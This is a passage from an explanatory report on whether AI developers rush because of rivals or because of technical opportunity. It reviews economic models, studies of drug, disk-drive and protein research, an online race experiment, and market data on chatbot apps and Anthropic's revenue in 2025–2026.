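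The rest of the formula represents the contest for commercial leadership. The prize, π, is worth half of the industry's final value. The contest's strength, κ, is 0.075, so a developer that finishes a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. Against two level rivals, a one-year lead raises its chance of winning from a third to 55%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle, bringing it to 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

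With these numbers, the three racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would cut research to 0.06% of computing power, stretch the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. In this model a sole developer would also have a hurdle of r and would make the same choice as the common rule, because it would bear all the danger and have no rivals.

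### Removing the pressures in turn

Racing therefore accounts for 51 months and 69 percentage points of risk in Gan's baseline. Gan removes one pressure at a time to find out how much of this comes from the contest.

| Pressures on each developer | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and only a third of the danger counts | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
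| No contest, and only a third of the danger counts | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, and all of its own danger counts | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% research share into Gan's formula for the finishing date.)

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from both changes. If the developers first count all of their own danger, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains by hurrying, including its better odds in the contest.

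Order matters less for speed. Removing the contest first adds 37 of the 51 months, and removing it last adds 32.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when Gan removes the contest first, 20% when it is removed last, and 44% on average. At 25%, developers counting only part of the danger explains more of the risk than the contest does. This is still an effect of having rivals, but it can occur even if developers don't fear losing.

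### Where the contest gets its strength

The 18 months in Gan's comparison are an input from the same worked example. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The fitted contest is what remains of the 8.3% after subtracting discounting and the shared danger, so it includes any other reason developers have to hurry. The contest accounts for about 94% of the gap between the two hurdles, and Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely fixes this figure.

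Gan's model leaves out revenue as a reason to move faster. Developers in it earn nothing from customers until the takeoff ends, so they gain nothing by selling a better AI model sooner. Gan does not calculate how large such a gain would have to be to replace the contest, but the paper's equations allow it. Suppose finishing a month earlier raised a developer's final value by 2.5% for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as new customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Because each developer gives triple weight to its private gains, this would add 7.5 points to the hurdle, the same amount as the contest does. Even without a contest, developers would then put half their computing power into research and finish in 18 months.

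A common rule would also have a different hurdle, 2.75% instead of 0.25%, so the takeoff would last about 37 months rather than 69 and carry a 33% chance of catastrophe rather than 6%. Some racing would remain, because each developer would still count only a third of the danger, but much of the delay would disappear. Nobody has measured the gain from finishing a month earlier, but 2.5% is plausible given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown, though some of that growth may have come from competitors.

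Leaving out revenue could also bias the result the other way. Computing power used for research can't serve customers, but the developers in Gan's model lose no income by diverting it. If they did, they would need a stronger reason to put half of it into research, so the fitted contest would have to be stronger.

For some plausible inputs, no contest strength produces the assumed behaviour. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the shared danger alone lead developers to spend more than half their computing power on research, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median risks of 5% to 10%. The risk from an unrestrained takeoff should be higher than the overall risk these surveys cover, but their estimates are close enough to 11.8% to make the fit look fragile. When the contest is removed first,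 its share of the reduction falls from 69% at a 25% chance of catastrophe to 35% at 15%.

The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spend half their computing power on research does better by slowing almost to a stop or racing as hard as it can than by matching them, so half is never its best choice. The fit fails too if models in use cause more than about 79% of the danger, or if a year's pause leaves the risk above about 49% (Gan assumes 40%).

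Gan also varied the size of the prize while keeping the contest's strength at 0.075. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, research falls from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. The effect of rivalry therefore depends on how much a developer gains by finishing ahead. Arbel and Tokson dispute that gain, arguing that discoveries spread quickly and customers switch easily. In Gan's model, if every developer published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave much out, so part of the contest would remain.

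### When both developers would choose to go fast

Two developers can keep the same speed even when their reason for it changes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers choose any speed from 0 to 1 while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g. A disaster that ends both developers' profits is possible only once the leading model gets ahead of safety knowledge. A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

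In the simplest case, the danger is a constant λ whenever the leading model is ahead of safety knowledge. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both developers race at full speed and earn more than they would by *pacing*, or keeping level with safety knowledge. They would reject a pact to pace even if someone could enforce it, so their speed comes from technical opportunity rather than rivalry.

If λ lies between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. The developers would earn more by pacing together, but one that slows down while the other keeps going gives up its position. The developers in this range are racing compared with how they would act under a common rule, but not compared with having no rivals, because the same payoffs imply that a sole developer would also go at full speed. It would keep the whole gain α from its progress, while two developers advancing together each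 lose β of it to the other. In Gan's model both comparisons give 69 months, but that agreement results from Gan's assumptions.

If λ is above (1 − g)α, full-speed racing can't last, because a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the middle range of λ runs from 0.5 to 1. In general that range is (1 − g)β wide, so it shrinks to zero as β, the harm from a rival's progress, falls to zero.

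Secrecy makes pacing harder. If two developers can see each other's models only after release, one can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the other would respond sooner if each company admitted outside evaluators, as Anthropic has agreed to do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts a larger share to speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do this because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches,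 a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

They also expect that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, by contrast, a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others at the baseline, and with a smaller prize it would make them speed up. If one developer cut its research to the common-rule level, the other two would drop only from 50% to 35%. Rivals can therefore ignore a developer's restraint even when the contest is the main reason they are hurrying.

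### How opportunity can feed a race

All these models treat technical opportunity and rivalry as separate inputs, but a richer opportunity can increase the effect of rivalry. In the patent example, adding a rival raises each company's discovery rate by 0.34 when the prize is 1 and by 1.35, about four times as much, when the prize is 3. In Gan's model, at the fitted contest strength, raising the prize from a quarter of the industry's final value to three quarters raises the share of computing power used for research from 8% to 95%, the maximum. Without a contest, the size of the prize doesn't affect speed, because every developer has the same chance of winning it.

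An AI that speeds up AI research therefore gives a developer reason to hurry even without rivals, and reason to fear any rival that has one. The percentage of the speed due to each motive may have no single value, for the same reason that Gan's percentages depend on the order of removal.

More opportunity doesn't always add to the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, companies with few competitors may use the extra resources to do more safety work alongside capability research. Faster development can also offset part of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, when safety research became 25% more productive, racing developers raised their research share from 50% to 61%. The risk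 fell only to 66%, compared with 63% if they had kept to the old speed.

Another model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), more cleanly separates the effect of rivalry from that of the technology's own profitability. Two companies advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, and each decides when to stop for good. If each can see at once when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a company would if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. The lower limit rises when the technology is more profitable in itself, and the upper limit rises when profits depend more on being ahead.

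In the main example, a company's profit depends on the size of the prize, which grows with its own technology, and on its share of that prize, which depends on its lead. For illustration, suppose the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 and the share's sensitivity to the lead is 1. A monopolist would then stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competitors could go as far as 3.5, so competition adds up to about 1.6. If the prize instead grows at 0.8 and the sensitivity is 0, the monopolist and the competitors all stop at 3.5, so competition adds nothing.

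Another example in that paper shows a limit on how much opportunity can intensify a race. When the technology lowers production costs, a larger market leads both the monopolist and the competitors to stop earlier.

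## How have researchers separated rivalry from opportunity in other fields?

Economists can remove rivals from a model but not from a real industry, so researchers who study drug companies, disk-drive makers and biology laboratories have looked for indirect ways to tell whether people hurry because of competitors or because the work is promising. Some subtract the influences that affect every competitor at once. Others look for people who do the same work but care less about coming first. A recent experiment had pairs of players compete in a small race whose rules the researchers set.

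### Subtracting what all companies have in common

Economists have often cited the drug industry as a prime example of racing. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, asked whether drug companies really set their research spending in response to one another. If the first company to succeed takes the whole reward, theory predicts a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would gain by spending less but none dares to do so alone. The employees who signed the open letter on pacing AI describe the same dilemma about speed.

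Ten large drug companies gave the two economists internal data covering more than 17 years, broken down by research programme. The breakdown matters because two companies' total research budgets can rise together even if they never look for the same drug. Theories of racing are about single projects, so a reaction to a rival should appear in the programme where the two compete. The data cover drug discovery, the search for promising compounds, but not the clinical trials that follow.

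Cockburn and Henderson found that different companies' spending on the same kind of research programme was only very weakly correlated, and that the correlation disappeared once they accounted for technological opportunity. They concluded that the companies were probably responding to the same changes in demand and science. Lasting differences between companies mattered much more, and a programme's spending closely followed its own past spending. This suggests that companies find it costly to expand or shrink a research programme quickly, whatever their rivals do.

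Cockburn and Henderson then looked at changes in spending, since a company responding to a rival should alter its budget when the rival does. Earlier studies had found that such changes were correlated across companies, but Cockburn and Henderson found no correlation between programmes, either in simple changes or in a measure of "news" in investment.

We can calculate how much rivalry a weak correlation could hide. Suppose, as in the earlier example of release counts, that each company does what it would do for its own reasons, plus b times what its average rival does. Suppose also that a researcher has perfectly removed everything the companies share, leaving only surprises that hit one company at a time. If two companies react to each other, a surprise at one also changes the other's spending, so their spending still has a correlation of 2b/(1 + b²). The method avoids the reflection problem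 because a surprise at one company gives the others something to react to.

| b | Extra activity caused by rivals | Correlation between two companies | Correlation between any two of ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

(The figures assume that surprises are equally large at every company and that each of the ten companies reacts to the average of the other nine.)

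If only two companies compete, a weak correlation between their spending means rivalry can have only a small effect. With ten companies, rivalry could raise everyone's spending by a third and the correlation between any two companies would still be only 0.08. The correlation between each company's spending and the combined spending of the other nine would be 0.19, which is still easy to miss in noisy data. The drug results are therefore good evidence that companies don't match particular rivals move for move, but weaker evidence against mild pressure from the whole field.

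Adjusting for opportunity can also remove some of the effect of racing. When a scientific advance makes a field more promising, each company may spend more partly because it expects the others to. In the example, a shared advance raises spending by 1/(1 − b) times as much as it would without rivals, and the adjustment attributes the whole rise to opportunity. The method can detect reactions to a rival's unexpected moves, but it misses reactions to moves that everyone could predict.

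Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's own research was more productive when its rivals succeeded. In a winner-take-all contest it should become less productive, because a rival's discovery uses up part of the prize. They took the finding as evidence that companies learn a great deal from one another's work, though it might also mean that some fields were fruitful for everybody. Either way, one company's success did not seem to ruin the others' chances, which is close to what Arbel and Tokson argue about AI.

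Cockburn and Henderson don't claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour, because rivals could in theory behave in so many ways. A company's best strategy depends on what the losers get, how quickly discoveries leak, what each company can see of the others' progress, and how the companies differ, all of which are hard to measure. A newcomer leads the others to spend less in Loury's model of a patent race and more in Lee and Wilde's, so a mixture of the two could produce no correlation between companies' spending even if every company was reacting to its rivals.

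In older models, a company's past research did not affect its current chance of success. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, later let companies build up knowledge and found that, under some conditions, the company that is behind works to catch up. A few changes in assumptions can therefore determine whether a laggard gives up or speeds up. Cockburn and Henderson rejected simple tit-for-tat spending and thought the more extreme accounts of wasteful racing described the industry poorly. They could not say whether the industry did too much research, because they lacked a good measure of its discoveries' value to society.

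### Do followers hurry more than leaders?

Theories disagree about whether leaders or laggards try harder to innovate. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives, an industry he thought particularly suitable for detecting a race. He found that companies trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. This agrees with the economist Jennifer Reinganum's model, in which an established company has less to gain from a new product because it partly replaces one the company already sells.

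This pattern alone is weak evidence of rivalry. A company that is behind can copy what already works, while the leader has to find something new, so laggards might improve faster even if nobody cared about winning.

Lerner addressed part of this doubt by controlling for technological opportunity, for companies short of money, and for companies entering and leaving the industry. He also looked at companies that made drives only for their own use, and at periods with so many entrants that no single competitor's move would have counted for much. Rivals should matter less in both cases, and the effects were weaker. Copying should be about as easy for a company that builds drives for its own computers as for one that sells them, so the weaker effect among companies that made their own is better evidence of rivalry than the original pattern. It isn't conclusive, because these companies may differ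 from the rest in other ways.

Another explanation for the gap between leaders and followers is that leaders are reluctant to compete with their own products. Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated a model of competition among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to explain why established companies moved to new technology later than entrants did. Established companies had a large cost advantage and strong reasons to move first, but he attributes at least 51% of their delay to their unwillingness to take sales from their own older products. A monopolist would have that motive too, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with racing. This reluctance seems weaker at OpenAI, which has often replaced its own leading model.

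Comparing leaders with followers also can't show how fast either would go without rivals. If rivalry doubled the speed of every disk-drive maker, the gap between them might look the same. Lerner's comparison can show that a company's position in the race influences its decisions, which is evidence that rivals matter, but it can't show how much rivalry affects the industry as a whole.

### Promising proteins and the fear of coming second

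In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether the fear of coming second leads structural biologists to publish worse work. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it, and adjusting a model of its atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Those who publish a structure first get most of the credit.

Their mathematical model resembles the earlier example of a developer choosing how long to test, except that the runner-up still gets some credit. Scientists also decide how much to invest in starting a project, and a more important protein attracts more of them. Once a project is under way, each scientist picks the working time m that maximises

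e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · (expected share of the credit)

where r is the discount rate, P is the project's potential and Q(m) is the quality that the scientist reaches after time m. Like the size of the market in that example, P does not affect the best choice of m. In this model, then, a promising project makes a scientist hurry only by attracting competitors. Urgent work is an exception. Someone with no competitors at all might still rush to publish a protein from a new virus, because delay itself would be costly.

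Hill and Stein tested the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds nearly every protein structure scientists have solved. To measure a structure's potential, they used facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers, to predict how often the structure would be cited in its first three years. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citations. They counted a race when two teams worked on the same or a nearly identical protein and the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's came out.

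The quality scores are the unusual part of the data. One score measures how well the finished model fits about 10% of the X-ray data, which the scientist sets aside beforehand. The archive calculates or verifies the scores, so authors can't inflate them, and in 2014 it ran the same checks on every older structure. The measure of working time is weaker because it runs from the X-ray session to the deposit and leaves out growing the crystal, which is often the slowest part.

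The final sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein, and the main estimates use the 16,215 from ordinary university and company laboratories. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

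Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein first adjusted for three measures of protein size, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. This tripled the share of the variation in quality that they could explain, from 7% to 21%. But the quality gap between promising and unpromising projects shrank by only about a tenth, because promising proteins were not noticeably larger than others.

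Careless scientists might also be more likely to choose famous proteins, so Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. The quality gap fell to about 0.5 standard deviations but was still distinguishable from zero. The gap in working time fell to about a month and a half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves time.

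Proteins can also be hard to solve in ways that size does not capture. To account for this, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to solve a wide variety of proteins so that other scientists would find later ones easier. Only 19% of these groups' structures had a journal article attached, against 83% for the ordinary laboratories, and 3% were in races, against 8%. Any hidden difficulty in important proteins should have held back both kinds of team. The quality gap in the ordinary laboratories reflects difficulty plus haste, while the gap in the publicly funded groups reflects mostly difficulty, so subtracting the second gap from the first gives an estimate of the effect of haste.

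As a protein's potential rose, quality fell more steeply in the ordinary laboratories than in the publicly funded groups. The ordinary laboratories also finished promising proteins sooner, while the publicly funded groups took slightly longer on theirs.

The publicly funded groups took 0.6 years on average between the X-ray session and the deposit, and the ordinary laboratories took 1.7. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that competition slows scientists down, because the publicly funded groups often deposited a structure without writing a paper and their proteins tended to be smaller. Differences that apply equally to every protein cancel out when the comparison is between how each group treats promising and unpromising work. A direct comparison of OpenAI's release dates with a public laboratory's would have the same problem as the comparison of average speeds.

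The subtraction works only if hidden difficulty rises with a protein's potential by the same amount in both groups. The publicly funded groups chose less studied proteins on average, although the two ranges of potential overlapped substantially. They also faced some competition, so the subtraction may slightly understate the effect of competition.

Hill and Stein backed up these results with a survey experiment in several scientific fields. They randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, and researchers who believed theirs was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The random variation rules out project difficulty as the explanation, but the survey measures only what scientists say they would do.

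Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty in the cost of each repeat. They think it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Later teams can improve a poor protein structure, but an AI developer may not be able to undo the harm from a badly tested model.

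### A race with fixed rules

In an experiment, researchers can set how rewarding the technology is instead of estimating it afterwards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

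Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round, but they risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the game. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. Its probability was the proportion of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that was set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, the rules strongly reward a small lead. If the maximum risk of losing everything is 60% and both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the race and can expect about 103 points, even allowing for a 7% chance of losing everything, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 27.

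With a maximum of 10%, each player can expect 61 points if both always play Unsafe and 59 if both always play Safe. Two players who could make a binding agreement would then have no reason to prefer constant safety, so some of the Unsafe play in that group would not count as racing under the definition used here.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data did not support them. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how that person would play, but it did not. After seeing the early results, they added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

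The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after those hypotheses had failed. They analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of the opponent's move than for an effect of being ahead.

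Fernández Domingos and Han warn that neither result shows cause and effect, because everything both players have done so far shapes their next choices. Two players who begin aggressively may stay aggressive without either reacting to the other's latest move. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play, an opponent's Unsafe move was associated with only about 1.3 times the odds of playing Unsafe, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Accounting for what the two players shared reduced the apparent rival effect, as it had in the drug study.

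They also built a simulation in which successful strategies spread, including two that copy the opponent's last move. It reproduced the broad pattern across the three risk levels. But they chose the strategies after seeing the results, and the simulation fitted best when much of the behaviour was random, so it suggests a possible explanation without testing it.

Every participant had a rival and played under the same competitive rules. The experiment can therefore suggest how people respond to a rival's moves during a race, but not how much more safely they would act without a rival. Under the game's rules, a lone player who was sure of the prize and faced a 60% maximum would have no reason to choose Unsafe, since a single Unsafe round would add about a point and create a 7% risk of losing more than a hundred. But people don't always play the best move, so some of the 56% might have chosen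 Unsafe anyway, and only a group without rivals could show how many.

### Applying these methods to AI developers

To repeat the drug study, researchers would need to know how much staff time and computing power each AI developer gives to each project, such as coding or video. Outsiders mostly see releases and company totals. Ten drug companies shared such records, and AI developers could do the same in confidence, perhaps through the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to admit. Even then, a weak correlation would rule out very little, because there are fewer frontier developers than drug companies in the study and most of their relevant history covers about four years instead of 17.

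Separating opportunity from rivalry would also be harder in AI than in drug research, where researchers can often judge how promising a disease area is from the published science. In AI, a rival's product may reveal the opportunity, as OpenAI's o1 did for reasoning models. DeepSeek may have built its reasoning model in response to the technical news, to OpenAI's lead, or to both. A researcher who controlled for the news would also remove much of the reaction to OpenAI.

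Comparing leaders with followers needs only public scores, so anyone could do it for AI now. But Epoch's scores are so imprecise that the leader would often be identified by chance. The comparison with companies that made drives for their own use does not transfer well to AI, because a model that a developer keeps for its staff helps them build the next one and so remains part of the contest.

The protein study depended on an archive that scores every structure in the same way. Independent testers could build something similar by running one set of safety tests on every AI model, including older ones whose weights are public, although they would need the developers' help to test withdrawn models. The scores would measure how safe a model was at release but not how many weeks of work the developer put in, and a developer that cut its testing might still release a safe model by luck.

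Researchers would find it harder to identify an AI counterpart to the publicly funded biologists. Universities and public institutes train far smaller models than the frontier developers do, so they don't face the same technical problems or dangers. Comparing products within one company might work better. A developer may have one product with several close competitors and another with hardly any, and the same managers and safety staff may handle both. This resembles the comparison of projects led by the same scientist. Researchers could also compare a developer's launches, asking whether it tests less when it expects a rival to release something soon. They would still have to rule out that the products with more competitors are harder to test.

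Researchers could study rivalry through a survey or game with OpenAI's employees, since they can't randomly assign rivals to the company itself. They could describe a model that is due for release, randomly vary whether a competitor is close behind, and ask how many more weeks of testing the participants would want. A third version could say that a competitor exists but that a rule binds both companies to the same tests. This would separate the two comparisons in the definition of racing, which neither the protein study nor the AI race experiment did. Because the stakes would be tiny and the answers hypothetical, the results would be better evidence of the direction of the pressure on the people who make these decisions than of how many weeks of testing they would give up.

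## Do AI developers gain at each other's expense?

A developer has most reason to fear its rivals when rewards are *relative*, meaning that they depend on being ahead of others as well as on the quality of its own product. If every developer could earn more by improving its model, whatever the others did, technical opportunity alone would be enough to make them all hurry. Nobody has measured how much a rival's progress reduces an AI developer's profit (β in Fudenberg and Koh's model), but data on app use, business spending and share prices give some idea.

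### Chatbot apps after a launch

*Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that developers don't take customers from one another. It uses worldwide data from the market-research company Sensor Tower on seven AI assistants for iPhones and Android phones, from May 2023 to December 2025. The data cover downloads, daily users, and what users pay through the app stores.

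| Assistant, December 2025 | Daily users | Share of daily users | Revenue per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 392 million | 78.5% | $0.024 |
| Gemini | Over 60 million | 12.5% | $0.0018 |
| Claude | 2.5 million | About 0.5% | $0.076 |
| Copilot, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Grok together | About 45 million | About 9% | Not given |

Cohen and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after each of fifteen major launches. Across all seven apps, total daily users and total revenue rose after every launch, by an average of 13.7% and 12% respectively, although total downloads grew after only half of the launches. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the idea of an "AI war" over a fixed prize appears to be wrong. *Three Winning AI Strategies*, the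 later journal version by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, makes the narrower claim that launches reward the launcher "without measurably harming rivals".

Growth after a launch doesn't show that the launch caused it, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A market that is growing anyway will be larger 30 days after any date. In the first quarter of 2025, ChatGPT alone gained an average of 1.2 million daily users a day, or 36 million in 30 days. The whole market had fewer than 500 million daily users at the time, so it would probably have grown by more than 7% in the 30 days after a date picked at random in that quarter.

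The launches also came so close together that the periods studied, 30 days on either side of each launch, overlapped. Without overlap, the 15 periods would have filled 900 of the study's roughly 975 days. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted some of the same growth more than once, and they did not compare growth after launches with growth in quieter months. A comparison between countries would be more convincing. GovAI found dozens of models that reached Europe late or never, so a researcher could check whether the use of AI apps grew faster in the countries that got a model first. Publicity crosses borders, so this comparison would probably still understate the effect.

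Even if launches expand the market, a rival can still lose users to them. For example, an app with 100 million users might be on track to reach 110 million in a month. If a competitor's launch draws away 6 million users and its publicity brings the app 2 million new ones, the app ends the month with 106 million. A researcher would record 6% growth, although the app has 4 million fewer users than it would have had without the launch.

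Changes in market share give a rough upper limit on how many users a developer loses to its rivals. ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to about 79% during the study, while its daily users more than tripled. If it had kept 89% of the December 2025 market, it would have had about 444 million daily users, 52 million more than it did. Some of those 52 million people may have tried an AI assistant only because Gemini came with their phone, so ChatGPT's true loss could be far smaller.

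In February 2026, millions of users moved to Claude in a protest called QuitGPT, prompted by OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon rather than by a new model. In Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, one of the study's four researchers, says that OpenAI's active users stayed basically flat while Anthropic's rose sharply. He takes this as more evidence that the market is expanding, because the publicity brought in newcomers. But OpenAI had been adding users quickly, so a flat month may mean it lost users it would otherwise have gained. The protest at least shows that many people will change assistants when they have a reason to.

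Cohen and colleagues don't expect all the companies to keep growing at the same time. They think such growth depends on a fast-expanding market, plentiful capital and users who haven't settled on a favourite, and that none of these will last forever. As new users become scarcer, a developer that wants to grow will have to take more of its customers from competitors. Rivalry could therefore become a stronger motive after 2025, even if it was weak before.

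The study also leaves out business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue. In December 2025, Claude's mobile app was bringing in about 7.6 cents a day from each of 2.5 million users, or about $69 million a year. That is about 1.5% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June.

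### Customers who pay by usage

Programmers and companies often pay for AI by the amount of text a model processes, and many can change models by editing a line of code. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied usage on OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account had used more than five models, and 70% of accounts had used at least two providers. The average business probably switches less, because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI usage and attracts people who want a choice of models. Customers may also use two providers for different jobs, in which case a better model from one takes little business from the other.

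Vercel, a platform for building web applications, reported a much larger shift. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, open models, which anyone can download, processed 13% of Vercel's text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Open models could have gained this share without drawing traffic away from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If closed models had kept handling the same amount of text, open models would have reached half of the total once total traffic grew 74% over the four months. In a market growing this fast, new work could account for much of that increase. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

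Anthropic's share prospectus contains better but inconclusive evidence. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes a disclosure that models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently move to new models within months, so a developer that stopped releasing them might soon be in trouble. But many of these customers probably moved from an older Claude to a newer one, and a phone maker with no competitors would also make most of its sales from its latest phones. The disclosure would be evidence of rivalry only if it also showed how much revenue Anthropic loses when a competitor releases a better model.

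The prospectus also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent earlier, usually a year before. It was 900%, so they were spending about nine times as much. Such growth comes mostly from customers finding more uses for AI, which counts as technical opportunity, though some may have moved money from another supplier.

Other figures show how exposed Anthropic is if customers leave. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage, with little from regular subscriptions. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Revenue over those nine months was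 about $33 billion, so the five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them to a competitor would hurt, particularly because Anthropic has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power whether or not it uses it.

Competition from OpenAI may have slowed Anthropic's growth in the summer of 2026. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several of its Claude Opus models while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If he is right, a developer's revenue responds within months to how its models compare with a rival's, as we would expect if rewards depend on relative performance.

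He also mentions other causes, including customers' worries about how Claude Fable retains their data. Anthropic says in its filing that demand is seasonal, although The Irish Times objects that this is usually a feature of mature businesses. No company could have sustained growth of 88% a month, and even in this bad quarter Anthropic's revenue rose 45%.

OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Safak. Competition normally forces prices down, but a monopolist also charges less when its costs fall, because cheaper products attract more use. OnlyCFO notes that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense per dollar of revenue fell 81% between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If competitors had forced Anthropic to pass on all its savings, that ratio would have stayed roughly constant.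 Up to June 2026, before the large price cuts, Anthropic therefore kept a good part of its savings, which suggests that price competition was fairly mild during that period.

### What share prices could show

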